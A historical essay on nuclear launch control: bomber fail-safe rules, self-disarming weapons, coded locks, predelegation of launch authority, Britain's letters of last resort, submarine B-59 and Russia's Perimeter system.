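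The Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958) lists the themes of the campaign, drawn from Soviet broadcasts that the American agency monitored. One was that American officers might fail to recall their planes in time. This objection misunderstood the design, because bombers did not need to be recalled before they reached the turnaround point. Another was that the Soviet Union might mistake a Strategic Air Command flight for a real attack. The procedure did not address this risk, since a bomber sent up on a false alarm would follow the same path until it turned back as one on its way to Moscow.

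The danger would be greater if both countries used the rule. A false alarm in one country would send its bombers into the air, and the other country would detect them on radar and launch its own. Each side would then see real aircraft that seemed to confirm the false alarm. Both forces might still turn back, but their leaders would be deciding whether to send the "go" word based on evidence that their own precautions had helped create.

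The United States replied by proposing international inspection of the Arctic. Eisenhower wrote that growing capabilities for surprise attack made it necessary "to establish measures to allay fears" (*Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, 1958). The debate ended on 2 May with votes on both drafts (UN Security Council, *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting*, 1958). Ten members voted for the American draft, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. The Soviet draft, which called on the United States to stop the flights, lost by nine votes to one, with Sweden abstaining.

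The American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, said that the Soviet Union wanted to keep the bombers on the ground, where they would be "sitting ducks for a surprise attack". His Soviet counterpart, Arkady Sobolev, answered that inspection would not remove the threat of a sudden war and that only an end to the flights could. Inspectors might have shown that no large attack was being prepared, but they could not have told Moscow whether a particular bomber's crew had received its "go" word. Grounding the aircraft would have removed that ambiguity but restored the vulnerability that RAND had described.

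### Head Start

That autumn the command tried keeping armed bombers in the air continuously. In an exercise called Head Start, B-52s flew from Loring Air Force Base in Maine between 15 September and 15 December 1958, on a route over Canada and Greenland. They refuelled in flight and listened for coded "Foxtrot" messages by radio.

Test messages came frequently and required no answer. Burr explains that a "no test" Foxtrot message would have committed the crew to combat. The tests served as a one-way heartbeat signal that let crews, but not headquarters, check the link. But crews also spent months hearing harmless versions of the most dangerous order they could receive, and had to notice when one was different.

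In *SAC Maneuver of Sealed-Pit Weapons* (1958), General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reported that 108 of 116 scheduled aircraft got into the air between 3 and 31 October and flew almost 93% of the planned hours, with no accidents. Twining, writing within weeks of the event, dates the first flights with nuclear weapons to 3 October, while Burr puts Eisenhower's permission in the middle of the month. The 93% figure measures flying time, so it shows that the bombers could stay up but not how well the messages got through.

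Officials worried about crashes, since a B-52 had caught fire at Loring in June and another had crashed near the base in early September. John McCone of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted the exercise confined to Loring, so that if a crash set off a bomb's conventional explosives, the radioactive material would contaminate only one base. Airborne alert later became routine but ended after armed B-52s crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, spreading radioactive debris. Positive control could not have prevented either accident, because it only kept bombers from attacking without an order. It also encouraged the Air Force to fly armed aircraft more often.

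### When the "go" is a mistake

The turnaround rule offers no protection once a crew accepts a "go" message. An enemy might forge the message, a controller might send a real one by mistake, or a crew might misread a test. Authentication makes forgery difficult, but it does little to stop an authorized person from sending a valid code in error.

Crews must mistakenly believe they have received a "go" order far less often than they miss a real one. If one crew in 100 misses a real order, the attack loses 1% of its strength, but if one in 100 wrongly believes it has heard one, a nuclear bomber is on its way to the Soviet Union. It is hard to confirm from experience that such mistakes are rare enough.

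Strategic Air Command reported that it had flown more than 6,000 airborne alert sorties by 1961, and no crew had attacked by mistake. Under a standard statistical rule, 6,000 trials without a failure justify 95% confidence only that the chance of failure is below about three in 6,000, or one in 2,000. Deaile writes that the command kept 12 bombers on airborne alert before the Cuban missile crisis. If each sortie lasted 24 hours, that makes 4,380 sorties a year, and an error rate of one in 2,000 would produce about two mistaken attacks annually. The true rate was surely much lower, but the reasons for thinking so come from the procedures and the people, because the flying record is too short to show it.

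A recall could have undone a mistaken "go" order. In 1958 the command listed recall among the messages it wanted to send over its own radio network, but Air Force headquarters refused to fund the network because it duplicated the existing one. The war plan of 1961 still had no recall. Adding one would have created a new danger in wartime, because an enemy who obtained the code could have sent the whole force home.

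No machine enforced the rule on the B-52 either. In a film made in 1963–64 to rebut *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe*, the Air Force said that crew members had to act together, starting by authenticating their orders. Don Clawson, a former Air Force pilot whom Burr quotes, recalled that the electronic interlock shown in films did not exist and that the "total reliance" on the crews' integrity still amazed him. Positive control relied on trustworthy crews to follow an instruction, and the bombs would not have stopped a crew that chose to fly past its turnaround point without a "go".

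### Mines and rockets that disarm themselves

An unmanned weapon needs a mechanism to do what the bomber crews did. Diplomats wrote a requirement for such a mechanism into international law half a century before the bombers had their procedure. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, and many drifted away. China's delegation told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that the mines had since killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians.

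Hague Convention VIII forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose. The mooring cable works like the air line in Westinghouse's train brake, since a mechanism can detect the loss of tension and disarm the mine. States that did not yet have such mines promised only to convert their stocks as soon as possible, which was a large loophole.

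Unlike a bomber, a drifting mine cannot have its order renewed. When the hour is up, it becomes harmless, even if the war is still going on around it and its owner would like it to stay live. The rule therefore always makes the mine somewhat less useful to the navy, but it works without a communications link, so an enemy has nothing to jam and no "go" message to forge.

Later rules for landmines use the same idea and set limits on how often the mechanism may fail. Under the 1996 version of Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it inoperable when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out, so that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

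If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may remain after a month and up to ten after four months. The backup must disable at least 99% of the mines that the first mechanism does not. A battery suits this role because it runs down whether or not anything else in the mine works. But ten live mines can still kill ten people, and for the first month all 10,000 may be active, with no way to deactivate them remotely. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that switch themselves off.

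Rocket test ranges work on a shorter timescale, because a rocket that veers off course can reach a town within minutes. A safety officer on the ground can usually send a signal that cuts off the engines or blows the rocket apart. A rocket whose radio has failed can't receive that signal, so some test vehicles are built to destroy themselves or shut down if a continuous tone from the ground disappears for longer than a set time.

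A default like this can destroy a working rocket, because hot exhaust gas weakens radio signals and an antenna can end up facing away from the transmitter as the vehicle turns. Designers add receivers and lengthen the timeout, or they leave the feature out and rely on the safety officer. People sometimes apply the same rule by hand. In June 1962, when trackers lost a Thor missile carrying a live nuclear warhead over the Pacific during the Bluegill test, the safety officer ordered it destroyed because nobody could confirm where it was going.

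Such a system, fitted to a missile in service, would have weakened White's distinction between bombers and missiles. A missile launched on a false alarm could destroy itself in flight unless it received a confirming signal. But the controller would have at most half an hour to send the signal, in the radio conditions of a nuclear war, and an enemy could defeat the entire salvo by blocking it. Designing the missile to destroy itself only on command would give the enemy a reason to steal the code.

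### Locks that wait for a code

Permissive action links are coded locks that interrupt the arming of a nuclear weapon, so a person who has the weapon but not the code cannot set off a nuclear explosion by the normal means. American officials first wanted them for weapons stationed with allies in Europe, where in some places only a few American guards stood between a foreign air force and an American bomb. President Kennedy ordered them for weapons assigned to NATO in June 1962.

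Such a lock is a fail-safe default without a timer. A bomber crew must receive the "go" word by the turnaround point or lose the chance to attack. A locked weapon stays locked however long the silence lasts, and the code will still open it. The controller does not have to send a heartbeat signal, and a short break in communications affects neither the lock nor the code.

The lock also addresses the weakness that Clawson described, because a crew that ignored the turnaround rule could still fly to its target but could not use a locked bomb. Designers can also limit the number of attempts. If a lock with a six-digit code allows ten guesses, a thief has one chance in 100,000 of guessing the code. An enemy has to reach the bomb to use up the attempts, whereas he could use up attempts over a radio link from a distance.

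Once someone enters the code, the lock stays open even if contact with the controller is lost, so control of the weapon then depends on the people holding it. The lock also opens for a code that an officer released by mistake, just as it does for one released on a president's considered decision.

Commanders who feared that a lock would delay a launch had reason to make it easy to open. Blair, the former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had for years set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman. Whichever account is right, an officer who expects to lose contact with Washington within minutes will not want to depend on a code that only Washington has.

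Governments can reduce that fear by giving the codes to more commanders in advance. This makes the weapons more likely to work after an attack on the capital, but it also increases the number of people who can unlock them without orders.

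## Passing launch authority to others when leaders fall silent

A commander who holds the codes for a nuclear weapon still needs permission to use it. In February 1956 President Eisenhower asked his National Security Council whether an officer whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would not use every weapon he had. Two months later, he gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States, according to *All the King's Weapons*, a history of American launch authority (Knight-Boyle, 2025).

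This was the beginning of American predelegation, in which the decision to launch passes to someone else when leaders fall silent. How much that person could still decide depended on the orders he had been given.

### What Eisenhower's commanders could do

In May 1957 Eisenhower extended the permission to other emergencies, and officials spent more than two years drafting the instructions. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) names the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command among those who received the authority. To rule out a nuclear response to a minor clash, the drafters listed the kinds of attack that would permit one. These included a major assault on large American forces abroad, even a non-nuclear one. If Soviet-led armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany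 with conventional weapons, the European commander could have used nuclear weapons first.

The State Department has published part of the version for Strategic Air Command as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which sets two tests. A commander could act to defend American territory or forces when there was clearly no time for the president or a successor to decide. The test for retaliating after a nuclear attack on the United States was stricter. Immediate communication between the president and the Defense Department had to be impossible, and officials had to have authenticated the attack and been unable to reach the Joint Chiefs. The government still withholds the instructions for what was to happen next.

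A commander could retaliate on his own authority only if he had lost contact with his leaders. He could act on his own authority to defend his forces even with a working telephone, if he concluded that he had no time to use it.

The commander's permission to launch lapsed as soon as he could reach the president or a successor, but his forces might already have attacked by then. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the Atlantic commander to warn his manned retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

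Eisenhower also worried about how far down the authority would spread. He said in 1958 that giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. Records published by the National Security Archive show that he did not want the authority to reach officers such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without specific presidential approval. But an attack could kill a top commander as well as a president. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that by late 1968 the instructions for the main nuclear commands explained how a commander's "personal authority" would pass to someone else if he was unavailable.

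### How long the permissions lasted

In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that under these arrangements a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". According to *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014), Kennedy neither signed new instructions nor revoked the old ones, because he feared that overruling a revered general would hurt his standing at the Pentagon. General Power of Strategic Air Command had no doubt that he could send the "go" code if he lost contact with Kennedy. This was still the case during the Cuban missile crisis.

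President Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964, on the understanding that it was basically the same as Eisenhower's. An aide's notes from that month show that the succession was uncertain. Commanders who could not reach the president were to turn to the vice president or, if there was none, to the defense secretary. There was no vice president at the time, and Burr points out that the Speaker of the House was legally next in line.

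These orders, code-named "Furtherance," applied if the president had been killed or could not be found. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) record that the defense secretary, Clark Clifford, told Johnson on 14 October 1968 that the existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked, and for a nuclear response even to a conventional attack. Clifford proposed allowing a limited response against one country, and a conventional response to a conventional attack. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old version, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

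Until then, predelegation had left less to human judgement than it seemed to. A commander had to judge whether the conditions were met, but his orders largely determined the response. Even if he correctly concluded that the Soviet Union had fired one missile by accident, he was still instructed to attack two countries.

It is uncertain when predelegation ended. Knight-Boyle writes that the last formal authority appears to have ended in 1992, but Blair presumed in 1993 that such arrangements were still in force. That last authority allowed the commander of North American air defence to use low-yield weapons under severe restrictions, and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether some form of predelegation survived. Even without permission, some American submarine crews were technically able to launch their missiles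 without a code from outside until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device.

### A timer that admits a second controller

An attack could destroy a Minuteman squadron's underground launch centres but leave some of its missiles intact. The United States therefore has aircraft that can launch the missiles by radio. When a missile loses contact with its underground centres, a timer starts. If the timer runs out, the missile begins to accept commands from an airborne launch centre.

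The missile does not launch at that point. The officers on the aircraft need a valid order before they can fire it. In a test in April 2017, a control system aboard a Navy E-6 launched an unarmed Minuteman III from California. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) includes a photograph of an officer aboard the aircraft during the test.

The timer measures only silence, so a badly seated circuit card like the one in Wyoming in 2010 could start it just as an attack could. This is tolerable because a false alarm only gives another authorized crew access to the missile. But the missile will then act on radio commands, which an enemy may find easier to imitate than signals on a buried cable, so its safety depends more heavily on authentication.

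Blair describes a different Minuteman timer that is more worrying. A single underground crew can "vote" to launch the whole squadron. The missiles will fire at least 30 minutes later if the other four crews are dead or no surviving crew has vetoed the vote, so silence counts as consent. The 2010 outage lasted about 45 minutes, so a vote that reached the missiles just before it began could in principle have taken effect before anyone could veto it. This is much less likely because the missiles would also have needed an unlock code, a requirement Blair dates to 1977.

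### Rockets that needed someone to speak

A commander with authority to order an attack also needs a way to send that order to the forces. The Emergency Rocket Communications System was a backup for this purpose. Its missiles carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and could broadcast launch codes after an attack had wrecked the transmitters on the ground. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) dates the system to 1961.

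The journalist Eric Schlosser wrote that these rockets could send the "go" code if Strategic Air Command's airborne command posts failed to. Blair, who had served in the unit that flew Looking Glass, the main command post, replied that the rockets depended heavily on those aircraft. Looking Glass would have flown to Missouri, where six of the rockets stood in silos, and radioed the code to the Minuteman crews below. The crews in charge of the rockets, whom Blair says the Air Force chose for their "sonorous timbre", would have read the order aloud into a device that stored it in the transmitter, then launched the rockets. Looking Glass could also load a message and launch the rockets directly, but this was less reliable.

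If nobody sent an order, the rockets would have stayed in their silos. The Soviet Perimeter system used similar rockets, but its equipment could generate the order automatically. A country can therefore build a communication channel that survives a nuclear attack without automating the decision to retaliate.

The American channel might not have survived either. According to Blair, the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the United States might have brought down Looking Glass, and nobody in his unit in the early 1970s had much confidence that the plane could get the code through.

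### Letters in a submarine's safe

Britain's arrangement gives less freedom to the person at the end of the chain of command. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, with orders to follow if Britain has been destroyed. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) describes this as one of a new prime minister's least-known but most important duties. The commander decides whether the conditions for opening the letter have been met, but the prime minister has already decided what to do next, unless the letter leaves that to the commander too.

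The prime minister also names a deputy, so the letters are used only if both are dead. According to the encyclopedia article *Letters of last resort*, in 1983 a submarine commander was to open his orders if Britain had evidently suffered a nuclear attack or if naval communications had stopped for four hours. A long technical failure could therefore have led him to open them in peacetime.

More recent accounts describe a longer series of checks. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* reports that crews listen for transmissions from several levels of the navy and the defence ministry, and for BBC Radio 4. Arms Control Wonk (2007) says one of the last tests is whether the station's morning news programme, *Today*, has been silent for several days. The exact procedure is not public. Forces News repeats a report that submarines briefly went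 on nuclear alert in 2004, when a power cut took Radio 4 off the air for 15 minutes.

A wait of several days would filter out that power cut and nearly every other ordinary fault. Strategic Air Command could not have waited that long, because its bombers might have been destroyed within minutes, but a submarine the enemy cannot find loses little by waiting. The checks still share a weakness, because a submarine with a broken receiver would hear neither the navy nor the BBC.

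Faults on land can also cut the submarines off. In September 2026 a tethered balloon that lifted a 1,500-metre radio antenna broke up over Yorkshire during a trial. Campbell (2026), in *Key UK Nuclear Deterrent Link Destroyed Over Yorkshire*, calls the system Britain's only emergency link for sending retaliation orders to the submarines. The defence ministry would not say whether the cause was weather or sabotage. With fewer backup links, submarines are more likely to lose contact for harmless reasons, so silence is weaker evidence that Britain has been destroyed.

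The Guardian reported in 2016 that the options were said to include retaliating, going to Australia, joining the Americans and using one's own judgement. The government has not confirmed this. The defence ministry told the journalist Tom Pashby in July 2026 that it held nothing on the subject (Pashby, 2026, *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*). The Cabinet Office later confirmed that it had information about the options but refused to release it (Pashby, 2026, *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM’s nuke orders*).

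Because the letter is secret, a prime minister can threaten retaliation without being committed to it. An enemy has to allow for the possibility that the letter orders a strike. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, said that he would not have retaliated if the decision had come to him, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Trident on the Radio* (2008). A letter from him ordering no retaliation would have deterred an attacker as well as any other, as long as nobody knew what was in it.

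### More people who can retaliate, and more who can be wrong

The main argument for passing on launch authority is that it makes decapitation less useful. An enemy who could prevent retaliation by killing one person has a strong reason to try. If seven commanders can also order retaliation, the enemy has to kill or silence all of them.

Each extra commander adds less to the chance of retaliation than the one before, while the risk of an accidental war keeps growing. If each commander independently has a 50% chance of surviving an attack with a working transmitter, the chance that at least one can retaliate is 87.5% with three commanders and 99.2% with seven. If each also has a one in 10,000 chance per year of starting a war by mistake, the total yearly risk is about three in 10,000 with three commanders and about seven in 10,000 with seven. The last four commanders therefore add about 12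 percentage points to the chance of retaliation but more than double the risk of an accidental war. These numbers are made up, but the pattern holds for any similar case.

For predelegation to deter an enemy, the enemy must also know about it. Eisenhower's instructions were so secret that their existence became public only in the early 1980s, though Soviet planners may have guessed. Blair argues that both superpowers doubted that any method, including predelegation, would let them retaliate, and so were readier to strike first in a crisis. If he is right, predelegation did not remove the pressure to strike first that it was supposed to relieve.

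A commander may also wrongly believe that the conditions for retaliation have been met. If the failed switch of November 1961 had also cut Power's lines to Washington, one of those conditions would have appeared to be met. But the instructions also required an authenticated nuclear attack, and no bombs had fallen.

How much a commander's own doubts are worth as a safeguard depends on what he can see and whom he can ask.

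### Submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59. It was out of contact with Moscow and carried a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. The warships dropped small practice charges to signal it to surface. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, said the explosions felt like "sledgehammers on a metal barrel". The United States had issued a notice explaining its surfacing signals, but a submarine out of contact might never have received it.

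According to a National Security Archive text reproduced by Daily Kos (2003), the submarine's orders allowed the crew to use the torpedo if the submarine was "hulled", meaning holed by depth charges or gunfire. Blair writes that the Soviet leadership rejected predelegation because it clashed with a political culture of centralized control. If the report of the orders is accurate, the torpedo was an exception to that policy.

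Witnesses and people who knew them have given different accounts. In Orlov's account, published in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper while the submarine was still under water and shouted, "We're going to blast them now!" He then calmed down, consulted the brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

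Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, placed the crisis after B-59 had surfaced. In his version, as summarized by the National Security Archive (2022), American aircraft and ships surrounded the submarine with searchlights and gunfire, and Savitsky thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo to be made ready, but a signaller and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order to ready the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

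Arkhipov's own account, from 1997, is much tamer. He said the aircraft's lights had blinded Savitsky, who could not understand what was happening. A commander in that position, he said, could have dived by instinct and never learned whether the plane had been firing at him or past him. He did not mention his own role or say that Savitsky had called for the nuclear torpedo. He was angry that the story had come out, which gave him a reason to play it down.

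The commanders' draft report of December 1962 does not mention the incident. The Archive takes this as a sign that they meant to keep it secret, but they may also have left it out because little had happened. Several crew members later supported the claim that Savitsky called for the torpedo, but none of them had witnessed the exchange on the tower. He probably gave some such order, but the evidence that the torpedo came close to being fired is much weaker.

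In either version, the lost link kept Savitsky from asking Moscow whether a war had started, but it did not itself trigger anything. He had to judge from explosions and gunfire, which could easily have meant that one had. Arkhipov's second opinion helped because he could see something the captain had missed. It would have been a much weaker check if both officers had been shut in the hull, hearing the same explosions.

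According to The National Interest's *Did You Know?*, the captain and the political officer could normally have approved a launch together, and Maslennikov, the political officer, had agreed to it. Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be on board. The brigade's other three submarines each carried a nuclear torpedo too, and sailed without him.

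## Perimeter and other plans to retaliate without a fresh order

In the late 1960s, rival Soviet design bureaus were fighting over which missiles the country should build. Each missile suited a different way of waging nuclear war, so the government could not settle the dispute, known as the "small civil war", without choosing a strategy. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, a high-level commission recommended that the country ride out an attack and then retaliate. (Pavel Podvig runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces.)

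The commission had little choice because of geography. The Soviet Union had no radars close to the United States, so by the time it detected American missiles, its leaders would have had too little time to decide before the first warheads landed. Missiles in hardened silos could survive those warheads, but the order to fire them was less likely to get through, because an attacker would aim at the leadership and its communications.

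### From the first alarm to the launch

In peacetime, the Soviet command system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send the preliminary command, which connected the channels that a launch order would travel through.

If the early-warning system reported a missile attack, General Staff officers would check the alarm and then set up a conference call. The call probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If the leaders agreed, they would send the preliminary command from their "nuclear suitcases". Podvig describes the threshold for sending it as "not prohibitively high", since nobody was yet ordering a launch.

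The preliminary command also authorized at least one reserve command post to order a launch later on its own, if it could confirm certain conditions. A Soviet reserve post would have held this authority only from the moment of the alarm, whereas Eisenhower's commanders held a similar permission for years at a time.

The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Surviving leaders could choose whether to retaliate, and they might have let a single explosion pass as an accident. If the leaders could no longer be reached, the decision moved to the reserve post. Its equipment had to confirm that the post had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post, and detectors had to register nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

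The journalist Nicholas Thompson described an extra timer in a Wired article quoted in io9's *Russia's Doomsday Machine*. After detecting an explosion, the system would check whether any line to the General Staff's war room still worked. If one did, and 15 minutes to an hour passed without more signs of attack, the system would shut down, on the assumption that officials were alive to give the order themselves. If the lines were dead, it would transfer launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, possibly a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.

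The launch order would leave the bunker by several channels. One was Perimeter in the strict sense, a set of command rockets that carried transmitters instead of warheads, like the American rockets in Missouri. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig edited, the Perimeter rockets would broadcast the order and the unlocking codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they flew over the missile fields. Submarines and bombers could probably pick up the signal too. Silo missiles that received it could launch without any action by their crews.

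Many arguments about whether Perimeter is "automatic" are confused because people use the name for different things. The rockets and the silo launches certainly worked automatically, but people dispute whether someone in the bunker had to send the order.

### The test of November 1984

On 13 November 1984, the Soviet Union rehearsed almost the whole sequence, Blair later learned. American intelligence tracked two long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart, but the launches looked like an ordinary test.

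The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent a "fail deadly" message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the unlocking codes that the station needed to order a launch on its own. The station then sent a launch order to an SS-20 missile fitted with communications equipment at the Kapustin Yar test site. The SS-20 flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and one of them launched from its silo toward a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

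Blair wrote that in a real war the station would probably have been a bunker at Chekhov, 40 miles south of Moscow. It would have used a buried low-frequency antenna to reach command rockets as far as 600 miles away.

The test is good evidence that one missile could launch another, because American intelligence saw both of them fly. It is poor evidence about the trigger, because the General Staff switched the system on deliberately and there was no nuclear explosion near Moscow for the detectors to respond to. The participants must have simulated that step or skipped it. The test also could not show whether an officer would have hesitated in a real attack, since everyone taking part knew that the missile was heading for Kamchatka.

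### Whether a person had to decide

After the Cold War, the American defence analyst John Hines interviewed former Soviet planners for the Pentagon. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes records of these interviews. Two interviewees contradicted each other about the trigger.

Varfolomei Korobushin had been deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, responsible for their control systems. In December 1992 he told Hines that the country had a system "in place", called the Dead Hand, that would launch every remaining missile even if an attack had destroyed all the leaders and command centres. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger it, so "there was no need for anyone to push a button". Hines asked whether an earthquake could trigger it by accident. Korobushin answered that the system was off and was to be activated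 only in a crisis.

Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute, told Hines that he and his staff had designed the trigger, with sensors for seismic shocks, light and radiation. His director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it. According to Hines and colleagues, Surikov said it "was never realized". He added that Akhromeev had acted on the advice of a trusted general, Korobushin.

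If Surikov was right, Korobushin had helped to block the automatic trigger that he told Hines existed. Korobushin had a reason to exaggerate. He brought the system up while arguing that a Carter-era American nuclear strategy would have been futile, and an unstoppable response strengthened that argument. He also said that the command rockets would go into orbit, but they made a single flight over the missile fields. The interviewers may be partly responsible for such errors, because both records are summaries written from notes.

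Surikov knew more about the trigger than anyone else who has testified. He was also reporting that his own project had failed, which people seldom make up. But as a designer, he might not have heard if the military later revived his idea.

In Blair's account, everything ran automatically except a small team's mechanical steps. The account was second-hand, though American officials corroborated key details. *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) identifies Blair's source as Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Soviet nuclear command and control. Yarynich later clarified that people in a protected command post still made the final decision. Blair's version is much weaker if his own source corrected it. The journalist David Hoffman also put the decision with duty officers in a bunker in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, but he drew on Yarynich too, so he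 is not a fully independent source.

The best evidence is an internal memorandum from 1985, in which Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. The top command would have activated the system in a crisis. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes the passage. According to Khodorkovsky, Perimeter had entered service in January 1985. An official in Belyakov's position would hardly have complained that the leadership was neglecting an automatic system if it had just put one on duty.

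The dates also fit Surikov's story. Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, so he could have rejected the trigger at about the time of the test, and Belyakov could then have complained about the rejection.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a plan like this and explains why the Soviet Union dropped it. Leaders would have activated Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. If its command post then received no order to stop within a set time, it would have launched the rockets. After a false alarm, leaders could have prevented the launch only if their order to stop got through. Strategic Air Command had avoided making its bombers attack unless recalled, but this plan would have applied the same rule to the whole Soviet arsenal. When deciding whether to deploy the system, officials considered that they might be unable to stop the sequence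 once it had begun.

The testimony suggests that in the mid-1980s people in the bunker had to decide whether to retaliate, and that every step after that decision could run automatically. There is much less evidence about later decades.

### The command post under Kosvinsky Kamen

In September 2026, the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch, the Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, reported that Russia had greatly expanded a command post called Object 1335 inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) explains that its journalists had collected more than two million procurement documents from a public Russian database. Between 2018 and 2024, the military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site and enough steel to build three Eiffel towers.

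The documents mention at least 24 underground chambers, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026). The main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart. The military also bought air filters against radioactive contamination and earthquake-resistant air conditioning.

An order for steel shows that something was being built, but not whether a person or an automatic system inside the mountain would order a launch. For that, the investigators relied on articles by Russian officers, especially the retired major general Viktor Khalin, who had helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. In 2022 he wrote that work was under way to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty at the site. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on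 combat duty in 2023.

Khalin also wrote in *Veteran Missileman*, a military newspaper, that Russia could now retaliate in both an "automated" and an "automatic" mode. In the automated mode an officer makes the final decision. In the automatic mode, as Khodorkovsky explains it, the leadership first has to switch the mode on, and after that the sequence can run without another human decision once the programmed conditions hold. (Khodorkovsky, an exiled Russian businessman, founded the Dossier Center.)

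Khalin was as close to the present system as anyone who has spoken publicly about it. But he was praising his own work to fellow veterans, and he described what the equipment can do, which may differ from how Russia operates it.

In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) rejected the investigators' conclusion that Russia had revived the Dead Hand, writing, "You cannot reactivate the Dead Hand since it has never been deactivated." He pointed to a photograph the Dossier Center had found of a poster showing the history of the unit that runs the site. Planners had proposed a command post of "absolute" protection in the late 1970s. They chose this mountain partly because its rock lets radio waves through unusually well, which suited deeply buried antennas. Construction began in 1982 and had continued since. In Podvig's view, Russia had upgraded one of several reserve command posts, as any nuclear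 power might.

He also wrote that the automatic mode was not entirely new, because it "existed back in the 1980s as well". That seems to conflict with his own statement in 2006 that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response, and with Surikov's testimony that nobody built the trigger. All three could be true if the 1980s equipment could in principle have run without an officer but nobody had connected or used it that way. The difference between an unused capability and a rejected design matters for safety, because leaders can switch on an existing capability in the middle of a crisis, while a rejected design would take years to build.

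### What an officer with a key adds

Podvig doubts that it makes much difference whether a reserve command post launches automatically or relies on an officer, since the conditions for launch are the same. Either an officer deep inside a mountain sees a red light and turns a key, or the signal from the light goes straight to the key's circuit. The officer affects the outcome only if he might not turn the key.

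An officer improves the system only if he is more likely to refuse a false alarm than a real one. If he would refuse half of each, he halves the risk of an accidental war but also halves the chance of retaliation, and a coin toss would have the same effect. To do better, he needs information that the sensors don't provide.

When asked what he would do alone in the bunker, Yarynich told Thompson (2009), "I cannot say if I would push the button." Thompson suspected that most officers would launch, because soldiers learn to follow checklists.

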